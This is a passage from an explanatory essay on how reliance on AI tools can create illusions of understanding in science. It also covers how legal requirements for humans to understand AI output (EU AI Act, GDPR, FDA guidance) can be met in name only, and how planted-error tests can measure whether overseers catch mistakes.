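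Dividing the work also makes understanding harder to assess. A biologist may have some sense of how well she understands the cells she studies, but she can't sense how well a colleague understands the statistics. She isn't competent to test him, so she relies on his reputation, and he has good reasons to sound surer than he is. Scientists also choose theories partly for what they might explain in future, which is even harder to judge.

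Ylikoski then suggests seven more specific causes. The examples in this table are invented.

| Possible cause | Example from research on why patients stop taking tablets |
|---|---|
| Familiar things don't seem to need explaining | Nobody asks why most patients carry on |
| Describing what led up to an event feels like explaining it | The team lists every pharmacy visit in the year before each patient stopped |
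| "Explanation" has no agreed meaning | One member calls a theory powerful because it is precise, another because it is easy to use |
| Nobody has specified what needs explaining, or which part of a theory explains it | The theory might be about why patients stop at all, or why they stop in the first month |
| The reasoning is circular | Patients stop because of "low persistence", which means that they stop |
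| Confidence that a claim is true passes for understanding | A large trial shows that weekly phone calls help, so the team feels that it understands why |
| Understanding a theory passes for understanding the world | A student who can solve every equation in a model of patients thinks she understands patients |

Ylikoski offers these as hypotheses for others to test. He doesn't estimate how strong the effects are, and he allows that some may lead scientists to underrate their own understanding. The last hypothesis is probably the most relevant to AI, because learning to use a complicated tool takes effort, and someone who has mastered the tool may feel that they have mastered its subject.

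### Four jobs for AI in research

Messeri, an anthropologist, and Crockett, a psychologist, extended these worries to AI. They read scientists' publications about how AI could improve research and sorted the proposals into four roles:

- An Oracle reads the scientific literature, summarises it and suggests hypotheses.
- A Surrogate supplies data that would be slow or expensive to collect, such as survey answers from simulated people.
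- A Quant analyses data too large or complicated for people to handle.
- An Arbiter assesses papers and grant proposals, or predicts which findings other researchers will be able to reproduce.

These are roles that scientists hope AI will fill, so the list isn't evidence that AI fills them well. Messeri and Crockett worry that scientists may come to treat such a system as a colleague. They cite experiments in which people trusted AI more when tasks seemed objective, and when the work was difficult or there was a lot of it, as is true of much of science. A scientist who trusts the system in this way could come to believe they understand something because the system supposedly does, much as people in Sloman and Rabb's experiments seemed to believe they understood something because scientists did.

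Messeri and Crockett describe three illusions that could result, and the hospital team could have all of them.

The first is the illusion of explanatory depth. The team's Quant correctly predicts what nine in ten patients will do, and its best predictor is whether a patient collected the last refill late. The team announces that it understands why patients stop taking their tablets. But a late refill may only be the first sign that someone is stopping, rather than the cause. Nobody on the team can say whether posting tablets to patients' homes would help, although someone who understood the cause could at least make a reasonable prediction. Messeri and Crockett note that even a very accurate predictive model may have little to do with the process that produced the data.

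The second is the illusion of exploratory breadth, in which scientists believe that they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those that AI tools can test. The Oracle suggests 300 hypotheses, the Quant tests them overnight, and the team feels that it has been thorough. But all 300 concern information in the hospital's records, such as age, dose and distance from the pharmacy. Some patients are bus drivers who stop taking the tablets because they need the toilet all morning. The records have no field for that, but an interviewer might hear about it on the first day.

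Scientists under the illusion of objectivity may believe either that an AI system has no point of view or that it can represent everyone's. The team asks a Surrogate, a language model, to answer a questionnaire as 2,000 different patients, with a mix of ages, sexes and incomes that makes them look like a cross-section of the population. But the model learned about illness from written text, much of it by people who like to write about their health, and none of the simulated patients mentions that arthritis stops them opening the bottle. If an Arbiter later gives the team's paper a high score and everyone takes the score as neutral, they are also treating an AI system as having no point of view.

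A better predictive model wouldn't reveal the bus driver or the patient with arthritis, so the second and third illusions could persist even if the AI did everything the team asked without error.

Messeri and Crockett consider the risk low when scientists use AI for routine work, or for things they could do themselves with more time, such as writing a program in a language they know. They add that even competent users can contribute to narrowing a field, because AI helps them produce more research of the kind that suits AI.

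### Losing the people who would notice

Messeri and Crockett compare what they call scientific monocultures to planting a single crop, which can be more efficient but may let one disease destroy the whole field. They describe a monoculture of knowing, in which one set of methods and questions displaces the others, and a monoculture of knowers, in which one point of view does.

Suppose the hospital's study succeeds, and four other hospitals start using the same AI system. The first hospital's interviewer retires, and nobody replaces her because interviews take months. The system counts patients who have switched pharmacies as having stopped taking their tablets. The interviewer would probably have discovered this by talking to a few of them. The five hospitals get similar results from the same system and take the agreement as confirmation.

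The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If each hospital used its own methods and had an independent 30 percent chance of missing such a fault, all five would miss it about once in 400 times (0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024). If all five rely on the same system and the same checks, they will miss it together about 30 percent of the time. Real research groups fall somewhere between these extremes, since long before AI they read the same journals and went to the same universities.

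The people who built the system may know about the pharmacy problem. Messeri and Crockett point out that building such a tool takes dozens or even hundreds of judgments, which become nearly invisible to anyone who adopts it later. A team may also use AI in place of a colleague from another field, and then nobody on the team is qualified to notice when the results in that field look wrong.

Messeri and Crockett support the point about lost members with an example from history. When nearly all scientists came from similar backgrounds, they thought their shared point of view was neutral, and the bias became visible only after people from other backgrounds joined. For the narrowing of methods, they cite social science, where cheap online studies led researchers to use more questionnaires and fewer observations of behaviour. These are precedents for what Messeri and Crockett argue AI may do. They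 did not measure whether scientists who use AI have any of the three illusions.

### Calculators, chatbots and objections

In *Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs* (2026), the psychologist Nicole Cruz compares language models to calculators. She argues that calculators may have made people worse at mental arithmetic, but that people collectively understand simple arithmetic as well as ever, because its rules are precise and anyone can look them up. Language models take over more complex thinking, their answers can sound plausible but be wrong, and users often can't tell where an answer came from. Cruz gives the example of Lord's paradox, a statistical puzzle in which two reasonable analyses of the same data lead to conflicting conclusions. A chatbot might give a different solution each time, and only an expert could tell which, if any, to believe. If people stop practising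 such problems, there may be fewer experts to ask.

Some early evidence supports this argument. Cruz mentions studies in which people who relied on language models learned less or engaged less with the task, but calls this literature very new and preliminary. She also accepts that some uses of language models may not harm understanding.

Cruz also makes a stronger claim, that language models cannot think because nothing in their design requires them to be consistent. This is much easier to dispute, since people contradict themselves too, and Cruz grants that they often miss inconsistencies in complex problems. But the comparison with calculators doesn't depend on this claim. Even if a chatbot had been right about everything so far, a group that couldn't check its answers wouldn't know if it started making mistakes.

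Cruz draws on Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil's essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, which several published replies dispute. One of these, *Against the Pathologization of Scientific Understanding*, argues that the essay mistakes the limitations of individuals for failures of the whole system. The objection is serious because ten scientists may each overrate their own theory, but the field can still correct itself if they attack one another's theories. Messeri and Crockett could answer that such correction requires scientists who know different things, and a shared AI system may leave them with the same blind spots.

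*All illusions are wrong, but some are useful* argues that theory can't exist without illusion, and that illusions only become a problem when scientists grow complacent and stop trying to improve their understanding. *Scientific Misunderstanding* objects that the essay doesn't clearly specify what an illusion of understanding is, and *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding* warns that the essay's imprecision may encourage the problem it describes. A researcher can check for an illusion in a single person by comparing their rating of their own understanding with a test score. A group has no feeling of understanding to rate, so a researcher would have to ask its members separately what the group could do and then check whether the group can do it.

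### Simulated scientists and real AI agents

Two simulations from 2026 test parts of the argument. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, modelled research as a long series of yes-or-no decisions about methods. Every combination of decisions has a score, and the simulated research teams search for a high score. The difficulty of the search depends on how many other decisions affect whether a given decision is good.

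An example with invented scores shows how a team can get stuck. Suppose the team must choose between questionnaires and interviews, and between many patients and few.

| | Many patients | Few patients |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Interviews | 0.2 | 0.9 |

A team that sends questionnaires to many patients scores 0.7. Changing either decision alone lowers its score, so if it makes one change at a time and keeps only improvements, it will never reach the 0.9 that comes from interviewing few patients. Another team that happened to start with that combination could show it the better result, unless every team had already taken the same advice.

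In the model, each team can experiment only with decisions in its own speciality. It can also copy a successful neighbour or, in some simulations, ask an AI system, which advises on only some of the decisions. Fazelpour and colleagues varied how far those decisions could be separated from the rest. They measured this as the share of influences on a decision, including the decision itself, that come from the same part of the problem. If the value of a decision the AI handles depends on that decision, three others the AI handles and four it doesn't, the share is 4 out of 8, or 0.5.

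Giving every team the same AI advice helped only if the problem could easily be split into parts and teams relied on the AI moderately. Otherwise, teams settled on similar strategies too early and did worse in the long run. Picking at random from several good recommendations did not extend the benefit to other kinds of problem. Advice that accounted for each team's other decisions was useful much more widely. In a real laboratory, such advice would require someone to write down how the team works, including habits nobody has put into words.

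These teams always know their own score, however, so they can't overrate it, and the simulation covers narrowing but not the illusion of understanding. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) studied the illusion in 2,301 simulations, without any AI advisers. Each simulated scientist took measurements in an artificial world that was partly patterned and partly random, fitted a theory to them, and sometimes copied parts of other scientists' theories. Louis and Dubova compared how well the theories fitted the data the scientists had collected with how well they described the artificial world.

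The simulated scientists overrated their theories, which was nearly guaranteed because they judged them on the same data they had used to build them. But the overrating increased when scientists preferred to copy theories that seemed successful. They then explored fewer possibilities, discarding bad theories efficiently but missing better ones. When they adjusted their copying to make their theories look as successful as possible, the theories got worse. An AI system that recommends whatever has worked best so far might have a similar effect, but the simulations did not test that.

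Simulations can show that a worry is coherent and under what conditions it would come true, but not how often real laboratories meet those conditions. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) comes closer, because it examined AI agents carrying out whole research projects. Its subtitle describes them as "Methodologically Diverse, Empirically Consistent, Interpretively Vulnerable". The diversity of methods counts against the simplest version of the prediction, in which researchers who share an AI system end up with the same methods. The paper also cites evidence on the other side from creative writing, where ChatGPT made individual stories more creative but the stories as a whole more alike.

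None of this work measured whether scientists overestimate how much they have explored. A researcher could ask the hospital team what share of the plausible reasons for stopping they think they considered, then ask nurses and patients to list reasons too, and count how many the team had missed.

### Questions to ask a group

A manager can learn a good deal about what a group understands by asking three questions. This suggestion follows from the arguments above, but nobody has tested how well the questions work.

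**Who can explain the result without the AI?** The group should name a person, who should then explain the result with the screen off. If the pharmacist names the statistician and the statistician names the pharmacist, the manager has learned that each is relying on the other to understand it. It helps to ask for a comparison, which Ylikoski recommends as a way to clarify what needs explaining. "Why did these patients stop in the first month when those carried on?" is much harder to answer with generalities than "Why do patients stop?" On Keil's view, one person who can answer is enough, provided that the others know to ask them. Having two such people would be safer in case one leaves.

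**Who has found an error in its output?** The manager should ask for the latest example and how the person noticed it. A good answer would be "In March I phoned a patient who was supposed to have stopped, and she had just changed pharmacies." "Nobody" could mean that the system makes very few errors or that nobody looks, so the manager should then ask who checks the output and against what. If the only person who found an error has retired, the group may no longer be able to find them.

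One way to test whether a team understands its work is to ask what it would do if its AI were withdrawn tomorrow. Suppose the team uses the AI's predictions to choose which patients to phone. If it would instead phone patients who were late collecting their tablets, and would need two more days a week to do it, then it has been using the AI to save time and is under no illusion. If it couldn't say how to choose whom to phone, or which of last month's predictions it should still act on, then it has been relying on an understanding that none of its members has. People may also be too optimistic when they answer, so it's better to switch the system off for a day and see what they do.

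## Rules that require people to understand AI output, and how they can be met in name only

Several laws now require someone to understand an AI system or its output. That person may be the employee who supervises the system, the doctor who receives its advice or the customer whose loan application it helped to refuse. An organisation can meet such a requirement in name only, by having all the right paperwork even though the person could not detect an error. This is hard to see from outside because the records are complete.

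Comprehension rules can require that information be supplied, that it be intelligible, or that people be able to act on it. A law on medicine leaflets, for example, could require the manufacturer to put a leaflet in every box, to write it so that patients can follow it, or to make sure that patients who get a dangerous side effect recognise it and stop taking the tablets. The printer's invoice proves that the leaflets exist, and a handful of patients can show whether they are readable, but someone has to test patients to find out whether they would recognise the side effect. Rules on AI often require an ability without saying how to prove that a person has it.

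### The people who oversee high-risk AI

The European Union's AI Act sets strict duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI in certain regulated products and systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. The act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer.

Article 14 is mostly about design. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The system must reach the deployer in such a way that the overseers are "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do five things:

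- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it with a view to detecting and dealing with malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt the system or stop it.

This is a demanding list, and detecting malfunctions is close to finding errors, the ability that matters most for a reviewer. But Article 14 only requires that overseers be enabled to do these things. A provider could point to an override button and a manual that describes the system's limitations and warns about automation bias. An overseer who never opens the manual has still been enabled to understand the system, and Article 14 sets no test of whether they do. Technical standards may eventually fill in the details, but they are behind schedule.

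The part about automation bias is probably the easiest to meet on paper, since one training slide can make people aware of the bias. But that awareness may not protect them, because the evidence that reminders help is weak.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a list of names, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. A record of two separate checks is better evidence than a record that two people attended a course, although both people may still be looking at the same convincing output.

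The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. Training is much easier to document than competence, so a certificate is likely to be accepted as evidence of both. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that in practice teams point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough. A chart can show who is responsible for checking the output, but not whether that person could tell a wrong output from a right one.

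A related rule has become weaker. Article 4 of the AI Act originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this with a duty to take measures that support the development of AI literacy. Under the new rule, nobody has to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". An employer could therefore comply by running a course, even if some staff learned nothing from it.

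Lawmakers made the change because they concluded that strict obligations did not suit every kind of company and were a particular burden on small ones. Employers can't guarantee what their staff will learn, but they could at least check what staff have learned, and the new wording doesn't require that either.

The same regulation postponed the duties in Articles 14 and 26 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. We can't know how strictly authorities and courts will read a word like "competence" until they decide real cases.

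### Explanations for the people affected

Article 86 of the AI Act lets people ask for an explanation when a deployer has relied on the output of a system listed in Annex III to make a decision about them, except for critical infrastructure systems (European Commission, *Article 86*). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

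This rule requires intelligible information, but only about a few things. A bank could reply that an AI system assessed the application, that an employee made the decision, and that existing debts were the main reason. That reply would be easy to understand, but hardly anyone could use it to find a mistake.

The right's start date is also unclear. Article 86 is outside the postponed sections of the act, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* lists a start date of 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so a deployer could argue that the right has no effect until December 2027.

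Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer makes a significant decision about them without real human involvement. A long dispute in Austria was about what counts as meaningful.

A mobile phone operator refused a woman, called CK in the court papers, a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she was not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet, which sells credit assessments, told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", but the score it sent her showed very good credit. The administrative court in Vienna said there were clear signs that the information contradicted the facts.

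The Vienna court appointed an expert, who concluded that CK should get her own data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to get a list of scores calculated by the same rule, covering the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

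The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the GDPR requires a company to explain in plain language the procedure and principles "actually applied" to a person's data. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation doesn't meet this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result.

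Because of the word "actually", the explanation has to be faithful as well as easy to follow. A fluent rationale that another model wrote afterwards would not qualify just because the customer found it convincing. The Court also said that the purpose of the right is to let people give their point of view and contest the decision. An explanation that is no use for this has failed, even if it is clear.

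CK can't tell whether a short summary is faithful. The expert's longer list was meant to solve that problem. Under the ruling, if a company objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. Austria could not automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret was at stake. This is reasonable, since a judge with an expert can check a scoring formula better than a phone customer can. But it works only if somebody complains, so a company that nobody challenges can send out concise, intelligible letters that are false.

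### Advice that a doctor can check

In the United States, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device can depend on whether the software is meant to help users understand the basis for its recommendations. Federal law excludes software for health professionals from the definition of a medical device, and so from the FDA's device rules, if it meets four criteria. The last is that its makers intend it to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the FDA's current interpretation in non-binding guidance, issued on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month.

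The exclusion is fairly narrow. The software that labelled moles in Xu and colleagues' experiment could not qualify, however good its explanations, because software that analyses medical images remains a device, as does software that gives recommendations to patients. Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify either, because the FDA considers a professional unlikely to have time to review anything. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has moved this limit from the third criterion to the fourth but still hasn't settled which decisions count as time-critical.

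For everything else, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give:

- the intended users and patients
- the medical information that the software needs as input
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, with the data they used and the results of clinical studies
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including anything missing or unexpected.

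One good example in the guidance is software that lists treatment options for kidney failure. It identifies the medical guidelines it follows, describes how the patient's details match the criteria for each option, and reports whether any expected information was missing from the record. This is much better than a paragraph of reasons because a doctor could check it in a few minutes, and the check would come out differently if the software had used the wrong lab result.

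The evidence that professionals can understand the software is still mostly documentation, though. The FDA writes that developers may need to test usability "in some cases", so in other cases a developer can rely on the labelling alone. The examples assume that the professional will have enough time and training. And because the legal test is what the software is intended to enable, the software doesn't necessarily come back under the FDA's device rules when a doctor accepts every recommendation without reading the labelling.

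### What could pass for proof

This table sorts the rules by what they require. The last column gives the kind of evidence an organisation might offer if nobody asked for more.

| Rule | Who must understand what | What it asks for | What could pass for proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers: the system's limits and output | Ability to act, but the provider only has to enable it | A manual, a warning and an override button |
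| AI Act, Article 26 | Overseers: enough to do the job | Ability to act | A certificate and a job description |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Staff: AI in general | Support for learning, with no set level | An attendance list |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Affected people: the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Intelligible information | A letter |
| GDPR, right to meaningful information | Affected people: the procedure actually applied to their data | Intelligible and faithful information, so that they can contest the decision | A plainly worded letter, unless someone checks it against the system |
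| FDA, fourth criterion | Health professionals: the basis for a recommendation | Intelligible information, so that they can review the recommendation | Labelling |

The wording of Articles 14 and 26 allows an authority to reject these documents. The authority could decide that nobody "effectively" oversees a system if no overseer has ever disagreed with it, or that a half-day course doesn't provide the "necessary" competence. But an inspector with 200 banks to visit can count certificates in an afternoon, while finding out what the loan officers would notice takes much longer.

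### A loan refused in error

Suppose it is 2028, so that Articles 14 and 26 apply to lending. Marta, who earns €2,800 a month after tax, asks her bank for a loan. She repays €290 a month on a student loan and €310 on a car loan, a total of €600, or 21 percent of her income. The bank's limit is 30 percent. Her current car loan replaced an older one in April, which cost her €350 a month, but the bank's AI system counts both.

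The system recommends refusing a loan and gives this reason: "Existing repayments of €950 a month take up 34 percent of the applicant's income, which exceeds the bank's limit of 30 percent. Further borrowing would leave her little protection against unexpected costs." The percentage is correct for those figures, and the policy is real. Jonas, the loan officer, takes 40 seconds to read the explanation, tick a box marked "I have reviewed and understood the basis for this recommendation", sign, and refuse the loan.

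Jonas isn't lying. He could explain the refusal to a colleague and work out that Marta would have passed with repayments below €840. The explanation is also faithful, because the system did reject her over the €950 in repayments. But to find the error, he would have had to open her credit file, where the older car loan is marked as closed.

The bank's records are in good order:

- **Article 14.** The provider's manual warns that debt figures can be out of date, the screen carries a notice about automation bias, and there is an override button.
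- **Article 26.** Jonas has a training certificate and written authority to override the system. The bank keeps the system's logs. For banks subject to EU rules on internal governance, following those rules counts as fulfilling the duty to monitor the system, so there may be no separate report on how it performs.
- **Article 4.** He attended the AI literacy course.
- **Article 86.** Marta gets a letter: "An AI system assessed your application and a loan officer made the decision. The main reason was your existing financial commitments."

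Jonas's signature may also affect Marta's rights under the GDPR. The right to meaningful information is aimed at decisions that a computer makes alone, so the bank can point to his signature as proof that a person was involved in this one. EU law limits that argument. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes an earlier Court of Justice ruling that a credit score counts as an automated decision when the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. European data protection authorities have also advised that a token human check doesn't count as human involvement. But Marta would have to show that the check was a token one, and the bank has a signed statement that it was not.

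Suppose instead that Marta gets the kind of explanation the Court suggested, and the letter reads, "We would have approved your application if your repayments had been below €840 a month." Marta knows that she pays €600, so she can see at once that something is wrong, even though she knows nothing about the AI system and has had no training. She can then ask the bank to correct the data, which the GDPR entitles her to do.

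The bank most clearly broke the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate, which doesn't require anyone to understand anything. The rules that do require understanding each have an accompanying document. Whether those rules helped depends mainly on whether anyone received a figure they could compare with something they already knew.

### What people remember of the forms they sign

Medicine has relied on signatures as evidence of understanding for much longer. Before people join a clinical trial, researchers have to explain what it involves in terms they can follow, and normally have them sign a consent form. Other researchers have later asked participants what they agreed to.

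Tam and colleagues (2015) pooled 103 studies in *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, a systematic review in the *Bulletin of the World Health Organization*. The share of participants who understood each aspect of informed consent varied considerably.

| What participants understood | Share |
|---|---|
| They could leave the trial at any time | 76% |
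| The risks and side effects | 67% |
| Some people would get a placebo, a treatment with no active ingredient | 53% |
| Chance would decide who got which treatment | 52% |

Only 55 percent could name at least one risk. That is lower than the 67 percent who understood the risks, possibly because some studies asked easier questions than others. Tam and colleagues found no sign that understanding had improved over 30 years.

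So about half of the participants who sign know that chance decided their treatment, even though this is a fairly basic fact about a trial and the form would have stated it. They also had more reason to pay attention than Jonas does, since their own bodies were at risk and he signs dozens of statements a week about other people's money.

The comparison isn't exact. Some participants may have understood the form when they signed it and forgotten it by the time of the interview. Many were ill, and few had any training, whereas an overseer is supposed to have time and expertise. The studies also tested only whether people understood the form. Finding a mistake in it is usually harder, so the figures may overstate the value of a signature as evidence of oversight. At the least, they are a good reason not to treat a signed statement of understanding as proof.

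Most people would still want researchers to ask for consent. A participant who signs without understanding randomisation has still had a chance to ask questions or decline, and three quarters of participants knew they could leave. The form also records what the researchers disclosed, which matters if a risk it doesn't mention harms someone.

### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, argues that requirements for human oversight can do harm. His 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examines 41 such policies. He finds that the evidence suggests people can't do what the policies expect of them. He also finds that by assuming people can, the policies make it easier to justify using faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing their problems. An agency can answer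 any criticism of its software by pointing out that a person makes the final decision.

The evidence for the first of these claims is decent but mixed. Explanations made people follow more wrong advice in most of the larger experiments, but seemed to help with the LSAT questions. Working conditions probably make the problem worse. Green told the *Financial Times* that overseers often have many cases to review and little time (reported in Hindi, 2025, *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*).

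The claim about legitimacy is harder to establish. Testing it requires knowing whether agencies would have dropped or repaired a bad algorithm if they could not have pointed to a human overseer. They might have used it anyway, without human oversight.

Some legal texts do fit his description, however. Under Article 14, human oversight is meant to reduce risks, particularly those that remain despite the act's other requirements. The FDA's fourth criterion fits even better, although Green was writing about government decisions, not medical software. If the doctor can supposedly review the basis for a recommendation, and the software meets the other criteria, the agency doesn't review it as a device. Overestimating what doctors can check would then remove a safeguard that might have caught an error.

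Defenders of such rules can reply that the rules are useful even when they produce little understanding, because they assign responsibility, create records and allow people to challenge decisions. Each of these points has some merit.

Without a rule like Article 26, the bank could blame the provider for Marta's refusal, and the provider could blame the data. Article 26 makes the bank responsible for choosing a competent overseer and giving them authority. Green worries that the blame will instead fall on the overseer, and that oversight rules let agencies and vendors avoid answering for the harm their algorithms cause. This would happen if the bank disciplined Jonas and left the double counting in place. The reply therefore works best when the law holds the organisation responsible and the organisation can't pass the blame to whoever signed.

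Records can help reveal a lack of oversight if someone reads them. Deployers must normally keep a system's logs for at least six months. Combined with the bank's own records, these might show that Jonas spent 40 seconds on each case and accepted 600 recommendations in a row. That would be strong evidence that nobody was overseeing the system, even though the bank had produced its paperwork to show that someone was. But the bank may delete the records before anyone reads them.

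CK's case best supports the reply about challenge. She could not have known from the operator's refusal that her score was very good on paper. This came out because the law entitled her to information and the information didn't fit the decision. More generally, the Austrian social affairs ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) describes an explanation as often the prerequisite for claiming compensation or taking legal action. People affected by a high-risk system will also be able to complain to a market surveillance authority, one of the bodies that enforce the AI Act.

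CK's case also shows how slow this can be. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in October 2019, but the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, saying the company had already told her enough. The Court of Justice gave its interpretation more than five years after she had won. Few people would persist that long over a phone contract for €10 a month, although everyone who asks for an explanation now benefits because she did.

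None of the replies contradicts Green's point about detection. They show that it's useful to know who was responsible for Marta's refusal, to have a record of it and to let her object, but all of these help after the bank has made the mistake. Green still wants algorithms to be supervised, but he would move the main burden from individual overseers to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that the planned human oversight works. Its proposal would then go through democratic review.

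If a regulator applied the same idea to Marta's bank, the bank would have to show, before the system went live, that loan officers notice when it counts a debt twice. Jonas's certificate would not be enough. Someone would have to give him wrong recommendations and see how he responded.

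## Testing whether a person can catch the errors they are responsible for

Jonas signed a statement that he understood why the AI system had recommended refusing Marta's loan. His bank would have learned more by giving him a mix of right recommendations and ones it knew to be wrong, and counting how many of the wrong ones he stopped. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way.

### How to run the test

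At Jonas's bank, the test could go like this:

1. List the errors that matter, starting with past complaints and audits. The list might include debts that the system counts twice and salaries that it leaves out.
2. Produce wrong recommendations with explanations as fluent as the usual ones. The bank could take an old application that the system assessed correctly, add a closed loan to the data the system reads, and let the system write a new recommendation. The credit file stays as it was, so that an officer who opens it can find the error.
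3. Mix these with correct recommendations in the officer's ordinary queue, with the usual screen, hours and targets.
4. Record what the officer does with each one. Count the errors that got through and the correct recommendations that the officer overturned.
5. Repeat the test with new errors whenever the AI system changes, because a new version may make different mistakes.

Staff should know that the bank runs such tests, but not which cases are tests. The bank also has to make sure that no customer receives a decision based on an inserted error.

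Omissions belong on the list because they are easy to overlook. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. People may overlook different errors than AI systems do, but a loan officer also has nothing to notice when a salary is missing.

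The explanation has to support the planted error. If the bank changed only the verdict, from "approve" to "refuse", the explanation would still support approval, and Jonas could spot the mismatch without knowing anything about loans. *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025) examined people looking for defects in video games. When the AI both misdescribed a scene and misjudged it, participants were right 9.8 percent of the time, compared with 30.6 percent for people working without AI.

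A test in a quiet training room at nine in the morning would probably overstate how well Jonas catches errors. *Session Duration of the X-Ray Screening Task Up for Debate* (Buser and Sterchi, 2018) reports that the share of prohibited items screeners found fell more and more steeply as the shift went on.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports a test of this kind on 12 people with teaching experience. The participants scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, from 1 to 5, and then saw an AI system's scores and reasons. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned participants that the AI could be wrong but didn't mention the changes. Participants disagreed with 44 percent of the 26 usable changed scores and with 10 percent of the AI's correct scores.

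Participants caught 29 percent of the planted scores that were off by two points and 55 percent of those off by four. An examiner can therefore make people look more competent by planting larger errors, so the planted errors need to match the size of those that cause harm.

Failing to notice a planted score often did no harm in this experiment, because participants had already given their own. They changed their ratings in only 21 percent of cases after seeing a planted score, and in 17 percent after a correct one. Jonas has no earlier answer of his own, so if he misses an error, the customer gets the wrong decision.

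### How many errors to insert

Suppose Jonas catches 80 percent of errors. His chance of catching two in a row is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, and his chance of catching 14 in a row is 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4 percent. If he catches all 14, the bank can say with 95 percent confidence that his catch rate is above 80 percent, because someone at or below that rate would catch all 14 less than one time in 20. Thirteen errors would be slightly too few. To show with the same confidence that he catches more than 95 percent, he would have to catch 59 out of 59, because 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.048 and 0.95⁵⁸ is just over 0.05.

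Suppose Jonas misses one of the 14 errors. Someone who catches 80 percent of errors has a 4.4 percent chance of missing none and a 15.4 percent chance of missing exactly one (14 × 0.2 × 0.8¹³), so they would do at least as well as Jonas about 20 percent of the time. That is far too often for his result to count as proof. If the bank wants to allow one miss, it needs 22 errors, for which the same calculation gives 0.7 + 4.1 = 4.8 percent.

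| Catch rate to show with 95% confidence | Errors needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |

The bank has to choose the test's length and the number of permitted misses in advance. If it gave Jonas eight more errors to find because he had missed one of the first 14, an officer who catches 80 percent of errors would pass about 7 percent of the time.

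Good reviewers also often fail short tests. An officer who catches 95 percent of errors has only a 49 percent chance of catching all 14, but an 81 percent chance of missing no more than two out of 30. Failing the shorter test is therefore weak evidence that someone is bad at the job, and a bank that can include 30 errors should do so.

All these figures assume that each error is an independent test of the same ability. Catching thirty double-counted car loans would show only that Jonas can catch that kind of error.

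### Why the test needs correct answers too

An officer who rejected every recommendation would catch all 59 errors, but she would also reject every correct recommendation. To measure how well she tells wrong recommendations from correct ones, the bank needs to count both the errors she catches and the correct recommendations she rejects.

The table works for correct recommendations too. To show that Jonas accepts more than 90 percent of them, the bank needs 29 with none overturned, or 46 with only one overturned. Some recommendations the bank believes are correct will turn out to be wrong, so someone should recheck each one he overturns before calling it a false alarm.

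Researchers face the same problem when they test whether software can catch errors. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a test of an AI system that looks for mistakes in scientific papers. The researchers inserted 90 mistakes into 15 papers to see how many the system would find, and checked by hand whether the mistakes it reported in 60 published papers were real.

### Fictitious guns in real luggage

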